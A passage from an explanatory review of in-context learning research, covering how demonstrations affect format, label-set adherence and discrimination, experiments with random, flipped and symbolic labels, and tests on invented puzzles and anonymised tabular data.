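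Demonstrations also affected tasks differently, which the averages don't show. With the labels already listed, demonstrations raised ChatGPT's score on TREC from 62.5% to 70.2%, while the share of readable answers did not change. Examples can show where "entity" ends and "description and abstract concept" begins, which a list of names does not. On RTE, an entailment dataset, demonstrations lowered ChatGPT's score from 81.0% to 76.4%.

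### Why the split can overstate the surface share

The formulas attribute every correct recovered answer to label set or format, regardless of why it is correct. A demonstration may have both brought the answer into the label set and improved the model's judgment, or the model may have guessed. If the 100-item example had two labels, guessing on the 35 recovered items would get 17 or 18 right on average, and the split would count all of them as surface gains.

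Another experiment by Long and colleagues suggests that which label is paired with each input also affects recovered answers. They replaced every label in the demonstrations with a wrong one from the same label set. ChatGPT's average gain fell only from 19.2 to 18.1 points, and the share of newly readable answers hardly changed. They conclude that wrong labels mainly harm discrimination and leave the effects on format and label set intact.

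On TREC, however, Llama 2's gain fell from 29.0 points with correct labels to 13.6 with wrong ones. About 60% of its answers became readable with correct labels and 58% with wrong ones, but the share of those answers that were right fell from roughly 60% to 40%. The format and label set were the same in both conditions, so some of the gain credited to "label set" depended on which label went with which question. It is hard to say how much, because a wrong label can mislead a model as well as fail to help it.

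A better check is to restrict the zero-shot answers to the label set. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can compare those of the allowed labels and ignore the rest. If the service returns only text, the evaluator can list the labels in the prompt and ask again whenever an answer isn't one of them.

In the 100-item example, suppose this restriction leaves the 65 readable answers unchanged. If the model gets 25 of the other 35 right, its zero-shot score is 75, so the score of 74 with demonstrations is no improvement, and the whole gain was correctly classified as surface calibration. If the model gets only 18 of the 35 right, its zero-shot score is 68. Demonstrations then add 6 points, and the split assigned 7 points too many to label set and format. A forced choice can itself be biased, so the evaluator should also correct for answer bias in both conditions before attributing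 the 6-point gain to better judgment.

### Evidence from newer models

Long and colleagues tested four models, all from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the full three-way split on models from 2025 or 2026, but several later studies test parts of it.

Restricting recent models to allowed labels barely changes their accuracy when the prompt already lists the labels. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested open models without demonstrations on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 72.4% when the models wrote freely and 72.3% when they could produce only allowed labels. The rate of invalid free answers fell from 0.22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 0.01% in the 31B version. Demonstrations could hardly improve how well such a model follows the format or keeps to the label set.

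This does not hold for every model or kind of label. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 open models on multiple-choice questions with several styles of option label. The models often gave labels outside the acceptable set, and three demonstrations did not produce a statistically significant improvement. In Long and colleagues' study, by contrast, five demonstrations made nearly all answers readable.

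*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) shows how much a format correction can remove from a gain. In one of its tests, models had to join the last letters of several words. The paper gives scores for the models' ordinary answers and for the same kind of free text converted to the required format. These are averages over nine variations of the task, in percent:

| Model | Scoring | No examples | Four examples | Gain |
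|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary answers | 33.6 | 55.0 | +21.4 |
| | After conversion | 60.7 | 56.7 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary answers | 32.1 | 75.5 | +43.4 |
| | After conversion | 57.5 | 76.4 | +18.9 |

Format accounts for all of the smaller model's gain and more than half of the larger model's. The larger model's remaining 19 points could come from better judgment, or from the examples prompting it to work through the letters one at a time.

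The same test shows a risk in restricting answers. When Qwen3-4B had to follow the required format from the start, it scored 41.9% without examples and only 27.6% with four. For tasks that need step-by-step working, it is better to let the model write freely and convert its answer to the required format afterwards.

The closest evidence on a recent closed model comes from a task with numerical answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and two other models predict how well reading questions separate strong students from weak ones. Four examples raised the correlation between GPT-5.5's predictions and the human data from 0.13 to 0.26, but among questions for students at the same language level, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples taught the model the scale's range and the differences between levels but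 did not help it rank questions within a level, which is the part of the task that most resembles discrimination.

### Choosing similar demonstrations

The results so far mostly concern demonstrations chosen at random or fixed in advance. Long and colleagues also tried retrieving the five training examples most similar to each test item. The share of readable answers hardly changed, but discrimination improved in all four models, from 0.9 to 4.2 points for ChatGPT, from 0.4 to 4.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from −1.8 to 2.1 for Mistral and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Llama 2.

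The researchers suspected that the models were following the retrieved labels, since similar texts often have the same label. To test this, they retrieved similar examples only from the wrong categories. Compared with zero-shot prompting, more of Llama 2's answers were readable, but its accuracy was 15 points lower.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how much of the benefit the retrieved labels alone can provide. They classified political texts with Llama 3.3 70B and the same version of Mistral 7B that Long and colleagues used. As a baseline, they predicted the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model to read them. Every prompt included written definitions of the labels. The scores below are F1 averages that give larger categories more weight.

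| Texts | Model | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Commonest retrieved label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| Political violence | Mistral 7B | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
| Protests | Mistral 7B | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
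| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.649 |

Format and label set explain very little of Mistral's gains on manifestos and political violence. Restricting its zero-shot answers to valid labels changed its scores by less than 0.01. Using the most common retrieved label as the answer achieves 75% of Mistral's gain on manifestos and 93% on political violence. Under the three-way split, much of this would count as better discrimination by the model, although the retrieval program had already found most of the answers.

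Similar examples scored higher than random ones in every comparison, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that relevant retrieval, rather than demonstrations alone, drives the gains. But random examples still raised Mistral's score on political violence by 0.087 over no examples, and retrieval cannot explain that gain.

The language model helps most when the retrieved examples disagree. In the quarter of the manifesto sentences where support for the two leading labels was most even, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time, while choosing the most common label was right 28.9% of the time. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, copying it was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for Mistral, which sometimes chose a different label.

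## Wrong, random and meaningless labels in the examples

A model can copy the commonest label among similar examples without working out what that label means. To test whether models learn anything from the pairing of inputs and labels, researchers change the labels in the examples and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The film prompt shows the three usual changes:

| Labels in the examples | "Subpar acting." | "Beautiful film." | Accuracy from recognition alone | Accuracy from the pairs alone |
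|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Positive | High | High |
| Random | Positive | Positive | High | About 50% |
| Flipped | Positive | Negative | High | Near 0% |
| Arbitrary symbols | Foo | Bar | About 50% | High |

Random labels are drawn from the allowed answers, so they keep the format and the label set but remove the link between input and answer. Flipped labels keep a consistent link, but it contradicts what the model learned about those words in training. Arbitrary symbols keep the correct link but remove the help that the label words' meaning gives.

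The last two columns describe pure task recognition and pure task learning on a balanced two-label task. The tester scores answers against the true labels, except that when the examples use symbols, "Bar" counts as correct for a favourable review.

### The small cost of random labels

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in the prompt. The models ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, the only closed one. (GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter open model ran on only six of the datasets.) They scored each model in two ways:

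- The direct method picks the label with the highest p(label | examples, review).
- The channel method works backwards and picks the label with the highest p(review | examples, label).

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models could keep most of the few-shot gain even when every label was wrong. GPT-J then kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no examples.

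Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, directly scored models lost 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the real label set. These models still had to choose among the real labels, which the examples no longer showed. Models scored by the channel method lost at most 2 points, probably because they don't have to produce a label. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was generally no better than giving no examples.

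For the direct method, showing which answers were allowed mattered more than showing which answer went with which input. Long and colleagues likewise found that wrong labels leave most of the examples' effect on format and label set intact. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, similarly reports that a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with no examples.

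Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, shows how strongly examples can influence which labels a model predicts. Six open base models with up to 8 billion parameters were given eight descriptions, each labelled with one of five nonsense words, such as "foo" or "vex", assigned without any rule. Liu reports results for four of the models, which gave the nonsense words 42% to 67% of the probability and the sensible answer, "dog", less than 0.2%. When all eight examples had the same real label, accuracy on items with the other label fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B got none of these items right, but it got 42% right when one of the eight examples had the other label.

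Random labels drawn from the real label set avoid this problem because they still show every answer the task allows. Evaluators can therefore use unlabelled reviews paired with random labels as a baseline, which gives the model the format, the label set and the kind of text to expect without anyone having to label a review. If the model scores no higher with correct labels than with random ones, the few-shot gain is not evidence that it learned the link between reviews and labels from the prompt.

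Min and colleagues conclude that models do not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. They add that models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the format and the label set. The data do not fully support the narrower conclusion. Three of the directly scored models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy there. The averages also hide larger effects on individual datasets. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

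### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected to averaging over datasets and repeated the experiment with different settings. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × percentage of correct labels

The slope b measures how sensitive the model is to correct labels. It averaged 0.309 across 17 datasets with direct scoring, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower performance by about 31 points. On a two-label task, random labels are right half the time, so the line predicts a loss of about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues found.

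Much of the disagreement comes from the settings. The main comparison by Min and colleagues used the channel method and macro-F1, while Yoo and colleagues used the direct method and plain accuracy. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method reduces sensitivity to label correctness. A more detailed task description in the prompt also reduces it, as one would expect if the description makes the examples less necessary. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task.

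The slope was steepest, at 0.815, on a hate-speech dataset, but that may reflect answer bias more than learning. Suppose 90% of the posts are harmless, both in the examples and in the test. A model that always gives the most common label in the prompt will score 90% with correct labels and 10% with flipped ones. Its accuracy falls by 80 points even though it never used the link between a post and its label.

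Yoo and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. When they balanced the labels in the examples for such lopsided datasets, sensitivity fell, but the slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Contextual calibration also reduced sensitivity while generally raising accuracy. Some of the damage from wrong labels therefore comes from answer bias, but probably not all of it.

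They also propose a ratio that applies directly to the few-shot gain:

share lost = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 68% with random labels and 74% with correct ones, correct pairing of inputs and labels accounts for 6 of the 24 points gained, or 25%. The model gains the other 18 points even with random labels. The 25% may overstate the contribution of correct pairing, since random labels can also mislead the model.

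### Symbols in place of label words

Random labels show how much a score depends on pairing inputs with the correct labels. To test whether a model can learn from the pairs when nothing else reveals the task, Pan and colleagues replaced the label words with numbers, letters or other symbols and used prompts that did not describe the task. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, four of LLaMA and six of OPT on 16 classification datasets. Because "0" tends to suggest something negative, they randomly reassigned the numbers to the labels for every test item.

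With random labels, scores stayed above chance but changed little as model size and the number of examples increased. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3, with about 350 million parameters, beat chance by around 10 points. So even a small model can recognise a familiar task from a few examples.

When symbols replaced the label words, small models scored about the same however many examples they saw, and mostly lower than they did with random labels. Large models improved with more examples, and with 32 examples the largest scored much higher than they did with random labels. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct label words. The largest LLaMA model did not, though LLaMA scores with symbols also rose with model size and with more examples.

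In the data from Pan and colleagues, the gap between correct and random labels was insignificant for small models with eight examples. It widened with model size because only scores with correct labels rose. This helps explain why random labels caused only small losses in the experiment by Min and colleagues, who used 16 examples and mostly models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

Symbols worked less well as labels on entailment tasks, where the GPT-3 models' scores rose less with size than on sentiment tasks. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the entailment tasks. The examples may not make it obvious that the labels depend on entailment, whereas film reviews almost immediately suggest a split between favourable and unfavourable.

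Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found a similar effect of model size when they used "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. They tested seven tasks on models from OpenAI and Google, usually with 16 examples per label. Replacing meaningful labels with meaningless ones reduced accuracy only a little in large models and much more in small ones. On RTE, an entailment task, OpenAI's two smaller Codex models were at chance with these labels, while the largest scored above 80%.

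The two studies disagree about davinci, the largest base GPT-3. It matched its correct-label score in one study, but in the other it often lost more from the change than any smaller GPT-3 did. Wei and colleagues say they do not know why. The studies used different symbols, templates and datasets, so the conflict is a reason not to treat either result as a fixed property of the model.

Meaningful labels can still help when a model can learn symbols. In *Seeing the Unseen*, symbols raised Mistral's score above its zero-shot level, but labels such as "gambling" gave higher scores at every number of examples.

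### Labels that contradict training

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples have to override what the labels already mean to the model. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in two-label tasks and scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score means that a model followed the flipped ones. With every label flipped, small models often stayed above 50%. The average for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a closed instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from a full reversal.

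A model that fails to follow flipped labels may still be able to learn from example pairs. On film reviews, the smaller text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" than with flipped labels, when answers counted as right if they followed the examples. Both prompts divide the reviews in the same way, so the difference must come from the words "positive" and "negative".

Instruction tuning made models better at learning from meaningless symbols used as labels, but worse at following flipped labels. With symbols, the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM gained 9.6 points from instruction tuning and nearly matched the untuned 62-billion-parameter version. A model that follows flipped labels scores below random guessing when graded against the correct ones. Untuned PaLM models scored as low as 31% on this test, but no tuned version scored below random guessing.

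The type of training data may explain this. Instruction tuning normally uses labels with their ordinary meanings, so a model can often succeed without using the example pairs. MetaICL, one of the models in the earlier random-label experiment, was further trained to solve tasks from examples, yet random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. By contrast, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports further training instruction-tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, which forces the models to use the pairs. This restored their ability to follow flipped labels to about the level of the untuned models or better, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

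Larger models may simply be more easily influenced by the labels in their examples. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped labels affect larger models more, with or without instruction tuning, and describes this as sensitivity to noise. Following flipped labels counts as learning if the flip was intended, but as an error if the labels are mistakes.

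### What the probabilities add

Random labels can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. If they reduce the probability of "Positive" from 95% to 60%, the model still answers "Positive" and its accuracy stays the same. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured probabilities as well as accuracy. It tested open LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of examples from zero to as many as fit in the context window.

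When a model could do a task with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. For Llama 2 70B, the average log-probability fell by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on AG News. In natural logarithms, these drops multiply the typical probability of the right answer by about 0.60 and 0.45. The models could hardly have reacted this way if they had ignored which label went with which input, so the result refutes that explanation for the small accuracy losses in the original experiment. It does not contradict the small losses themselves, because a model can become less confident in the right answer and still choose it.

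Kossen and colleagues also tested flipped labels, and this time counted an answer as correct if it followed the flip. Large models did significantly better than guessing, but they remained less certain than with correct labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. On AG News, Llama 2 70B's entropy, a measure of how evenly its probabilities are spread, was 1.00 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. A model completely undecided between the four topics would have an entropy of 1.39. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but made no further difference once they had seen enough examples.

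They conclude that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from training, and dispute the claim by Wei and colleagues that large models can override them. The two claims use different standards. A model that follows the flipped labels, but with low confidence, has overridden its training if judged by accuracy, which is the relevant standard for few-shot scores, but not if judged by confidence.

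The position of the examples also matters. When the labels switched from normal to flipped partway through the prompt, or the other way round, the models favoured the labelling nearer the question, even when the prompt contained equal numbers of each.

### Flipped labels in newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. These figures are percent accuracies for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, scored against the true labels and excluding unreadable answers. On tasks with more than two labels, "flipped" means that each label consistently stands for another one.

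| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On the duplicate-question task, eight examples with all wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points, which is 82% of the gain from correctly labeled examples. Learning the answer format cannot explain much of this gain because the scores cover only readable answers. The examples more likely reduced the model's bias toward one answer, since its accuracy was below 50% without examples, and seeing both labels could weaken such a bias even when every label was wrong.

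On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot redefine what label words mean. His main measure cannot support that conclusion, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review as "POS" or "NEG", so following the examples meant disobeying the instruction.

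Eight examples may also be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the meanings of "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" in financial news. An open model of similar size adopted the new meanings, but it needed substantially more examples than in the paper's other tests, where fewer than 128 were enough. Results also depend on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

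Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven open models of about 1 billion parameters. Three were transformers, the standard design, which gives the model direct access to every earlier token. Two were state-space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text, and two were hybrids. On 16 datasets adapted from Min and colleagues, the percentage of correct labels in the examples affected the scores of all seven models. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples lowered scores.

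When the examples had flipped labels and answers were scored against those flipped labels, all seven models improved on their zero-shot scores. Transformers gained most as the number of examples rose. Wang, Tse and Zhu take this as evidence that every architecture can learn new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, but part of the gain may not require learning. A model that classifies 70% of reviews correctly starts at 30% when scored against flipped labels. If the examples merely confused it into guessing at random, its score would rise by 20 points to 50%, which is chance. A score above chance is therefore better evidence of learning than an improvement over zero-shot.

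The closed models in these label-changing experiments all date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Outsiders could run the flipped-label test on a service that returns only text, which they could not do with the confidence measurements by Kossen and colleagues. The fruit-name experiment, where only the examples supplied the rule, suggests that current closed models can learn from examples, but it did not test whether they follow examples that contradict a word's meaning.

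### Why a model can learn a link and not need it

A simple calculation shows how one model could produce all these results. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "Positive" means favourable, and each example triples the odds of whichever meaning it fits.

- Correct labels push the odds above 1,000 to 1, but the answers were already following the usual meaning.
- Random labels cancel out on average, so the odds stay near 1,000 to 1.
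- Six flipped labels bring the odds down to 1,000 to 729, still in favour of the usual meaning. The seventh tips them the other way.
- With "Foo" and "Bar", the odds start at 1 to 1, and two examples make them 9 to 1.

In all four cases the model uses the pairs in the same way, but they change its answers only when it lacks a strong expectation or when many examples contradict that expectation. The calculation also matches Kossen and colleagues' finding that models learned correct labels fastest, then arbitrary ones, then flipped ones. It does not predict the plateau they found, because enough flipped labels would make the imaginary model certain that the labels are flipped. Bigelow and colleagues use a more realistic version in which each further example counts for less.

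Random labels lower scores only slightly on familiar tasks, which shows that models often do not need the pairing of inputs with labels there. Tests with symbols and flipped labels show that many models can use the pairing when they have to. The random-label result is more relevant to an ordinary few-shot gain on film reviews or news topics, because it concerns the same task with the same label words. A high score with symbols shows that a model can learn from the pairing, but that ability may have contributed nothing to the ordinary gain.

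### Learning a new name for an old category

Learning arbitrary labels is task learning by Pan and colleagues' definition, but the model may learn very little. Its ability to tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one comes from training. To label film reviews "Foo" and "Bar", it has to infer from the examples that the labels depend on sentiment, and which label means favourable. Once it has identified sentiment, only two assignments are possible, and one clear example decides between them. TREC's six question types allow 720 assignments, but choosing one still takes less than 10 bits of information.

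Wei and colleagues tested this dependence on familiar meaning by keeping "Foo" and "Bar" as labels but replacing words in the reviews with other words, using the same replacements throughout a prompt. Accuracy fell as they replaced more of the words. When they replaced every word, even PaLM with 540 billion parameters and the largest Codex model did no better than guessing on nearly every dataset. This fits the idea that the models had been attaching new names to categories they already knew. The result is not conclusive, because the models would have had to decode the words first, which Wei and colleagues say would be difficult even for a person.

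In the symbol test, everything the examples teach could be stated in one sentence, such as "answer Foo for unfavourable reviews and Bar for favourable ones". Success shows that a model can infer such a rule from examples, which is useful when nobody has written the rule down. It does not show that the model became any better at judging reviews, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models only matched the scores they got with ordinary labels.

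Kossen and colleagues came closer to testing a new category with a task built from private messages between two of the researchers. The model had to identify which of them wrote each message. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned from training how these two people write to each other. Every model tested except the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B did better than guessing, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. The models could draw on general knowledge of how writing styles differ, but they could learn which habits belonged to which author only from the examples.

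## Tasks whose rules the model cannot already know

Like the private messages, an invented task can test a model on something that was not in its training data. If the rule appears only in the examples, the model cannot find it by recognising a familiar task or by attaching a new label to a category it learned in training. A score well above chance is then strong evidence that the model learned something from the examples.

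A rise from 20% to 50% on an invented yes-or-no puzzle may mean only that the model's unreadable answers have become readable guesses. Even a score above 50% can come from a shortcut, such as copying the answers of the most similar examples. Testers therefore often compare the model with a nearest-neighbour program, which uses only this shortcut.

### Nine puzzles about strings, mazes and vending machines

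de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested the closed models GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and the open models Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine puzzles generated by small programs. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

In one puzzle, Pattern Matching, the model must decide whether a string of the letters a, b and c contains "abcabb". For example, "cabcabba" does and "cabcabca" does not. In other puzzles, it must decide whether a string has an even number of zeros, a series of moves solves a maze, or a vending machine's final balance is right. Eight of the nine puzzles have two possible answers, each correct about half the time, so guessing scores 50%. De Wynter also deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items to allow for memorised answers, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

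The models' average scores peaked at 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine puzzles, far more than few-shot prompts usually contain. But most of the best prompts also described the task. The description for the zero-counting puzzle, for instance, states that the label is 1 when the number of zeros is even, so a high score with that prompt may come from following the instruction.

A better test of the examples is a prompt type that de Wynter calls "word salad". It replaces the description with irrelevant text such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" but keeps the examples intact, so they are the only source of the rule. These are the best average scores in percent for the eight two-answer puzzles:

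| Puzzle | Ordinary prompts | Nonsense description | Best traditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Matching | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Vending machine, check the balance | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Maze, connect two path segments | 77 | 74 | Not tested |
| Path visits every point of a graph once | 89 | 68 | Not tested |
| Stack operations | 73 | 56 | 72 |
| Maze, start to exit | 63 | 54 | Not tested |
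| Reversed string | 61 | 51 | 72 |

(For the graph, stack and reversal puzzles, the ordinary-prompt averages leave out Mixtral, because those prompts were too long for it.)

On the first four puzzles, the models scored 74% to 92% with no usable description, which is good evidence that they learned something about the rule from the examples. On the last three, they did little better than guessing, so any success with ordinary prompts depended heavily on the description.

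Format still explains part of the rise. With two examples and no description, average scores on five of the puzzles were between 9% and 22%, far below guessing. The models could write only three tokens, so an answer that began with an explanation failed. When De Wynter excluded unreadable answers, the average slope of accuracy against the number of examples fell only from 5.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement remained.

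The controls for guessing are weaker. In one, de Wynter gave GPT-4o random labels in both the examples and the test, and most scores stayed near or below 50%. No strategy can reliably beat 50% when the test labels are random, so this control cannot reveal a shortcut. In another, all the examples had the same label. Without a description, GPT-4o averaged 48%, compared with 47% when the examples included both labels. De Wynter takes results like these as evidence that models cope well with unbalanced examples, but a model could also score about 50% by repeating the only label it had seen.

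### Related puzzles and traditional methods

The 31-point gap between Pattern Matching and the start-to-exit maze is the largest that de Wynter reports between related puzzles. A finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, can solve both. De Wynter argues that a general-purpose learner should therefore do about equally well on them. But two rules in the same formal class are not necessarily equally easy to infer from examples. The maze items were also much longer, averaging 429 characters compared with 40 for Pattern Matching.

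The traditional methods were nearest neighbours, a small neural network and decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. In three of the five puzzles where de Wynter ran them, the best of these methods beat the language models' average. The best individual language model beat all the traditional methods on every puzzle except counting zeros. Neither comparison is fair, because the traditional methods were trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models were given at most 100 and often a description of the task.

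### Learning by definition and learning in practice

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but a weak form of it. The first claim rests on a standard definition called "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner receives labelled examples and then labels new inputs. It has learned the task if

probability(error rate on new inputs ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

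where ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The definition does not say how the learner must work, and it does not require any weights to change. A model with examples in its prompt can therefore count as a learner.

That argument shows only that the definition can apply to in-context learning. A program that always answers "yes" also fits the description of a learner, but it fails the condition. Whether a model meets the condition on a given task has to be tested empirically.

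To test this, de Wynter built five test sets for each puzzle. One came from the same distribution as the examples, and the others differed from it by increasing amounts. In Pattern Matching, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Chain-of-thought prompts lost the most accuracy. De Wynter reports these losses as slopes, and the spread of the scores suggests that each slope is the change from one test set to the next. On that reading, GPT-4o lost about 11 points with chain-of-thought prompts between the most similar test set and the least similar one. With no description, the average loss over the four models was under 2 points. This makes "brittle" a fair description of chain-of-thought prompting here, but less so of the others. (Prompts that already scored close to guessing had little accuracy to lose.)

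De Wynter's definition is also stricter than the usual one, which requires a learner to do well only on the distribution that supplied its examples, whatever that distribution is. De Wynter requires it to do well on other distributions too. The traditional methods also lost accuracy on the shifted tests, except when counting zeros, so they mostly failed by this standard as well. The shifted tests therefore show a practical limit that in-context learning shares with ordinary machine learning.

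Even on invented puzzles, the ability to learn from a prompt comes from earlier training. De Wynter tested a small Qwen2 model with random weights on five of the puzzles. It produced gibberish and scored zero however many examples it was given. The trained version scored 73.5% on Pattern Matching with 20 examples and no description.

### Tables of numbers without column names

Real data can also serve as an unfamiliar task if the tester removes whatever gives it meaning. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 32 classification datasets from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare, removing the column names and task descriptions and rescaling every number to an integer from 0 to 999. A bank customer's record might become "486,512,77|1", where the final 1 is the label. A model cannot use knowledge of banking to classify such a row.

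They compared language models with nearest neighbours and with random forests, a standard method in which many decision trees vote. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Labelled rows | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 32 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
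| 128 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| 512 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

With eight rows, GPT-5 mini was close to the random forest and ahead of nearest neighbours. Increasing the number of rows to 512 improved GPT-5 mini by only 4.7 points, compared with 18.6 for the random forest. Nearest neighbours did better with 32 rows than GPT-5 mini did with 512. o3-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 1.8 points.

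Averages like these include datasets on which accuracy is not very informative. On one set of bank data, every method scored between 84% and 90% with either 32 or 512 rows, which would be expected if most customers had the same label. Scores differed more on a dataset about locating devices indoors. With 32 rows, nearest neighbours scored 33.7%, GPT-5 mini 59.4% and the random forest 61.5%, so GPT-5 mini must have done something more useful than copying the labels of the numerically closest rows. But with 512 rows it improved by only 2 points, while the random forest improved by nearly 8.

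The last column of the table shows the effect of training Qwen2.5-7B further on about three million artificial tables. Each came from a randomly generated network of causes and effects, and none overlapped with the test data. The model first learned to imitate a random forest's predictions and later to predict the true labels, in both stages from examples in its prompt. To avoid teaching the model to guess, Dong and colleagues skipped tasks on which the random forest did not clearly beat simple guessing strategies, such as always choosing the most common label.

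After this training, the model gained 16.9 points between 8 and 512 rows, compared with 8.3 before it. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Each prompt asked for 50 predictions at once in a strict data format that was also used in the extra training, and Dong and colleagues say that large batches cause more instruction-following errors, particularly in smaller open models. But the benefit of the training grew from 6.6 points with 8 rows to 15.2 with 512. A fixed formatting advantage would not produce that pattern, although longer prompts could make formatting errors more common in the model without the extra training.

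The original model's weak improvement therefore does not show a fixed limit on learning from a prompt. TabICL, a model designed only for tables, reached 80.9% with 512 rows, also without changing its weights during the test. General language models seem to lack practice at this kind of learning. An evaluator who tested only the original Qwen model could easily have concluded that its design kept it from using hundreds of examples.

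### Prompts with hundreds of examples

As models became able to read longer texts, researchers began to test "many-shot" prompts, which contain dozens to hundreds of examples or more. An early study was *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by Agarwal and colleagues (2024). According to De Wynter, its main result was that adding examples improved performance on problems with and without natural language, mostly in a single model. Dong and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour method because they cite the study as evidence that models can behave like nearest-neighbour methods.

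Reading hundreds of examples for every question takes a lot of computation. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces it by using mostly the same examples for every question, so that the system can store its processing of them and reuse it, and choosing the rest for their similarity to the question. This matched or beat the best other selection method with as little as a tenth of the computation.

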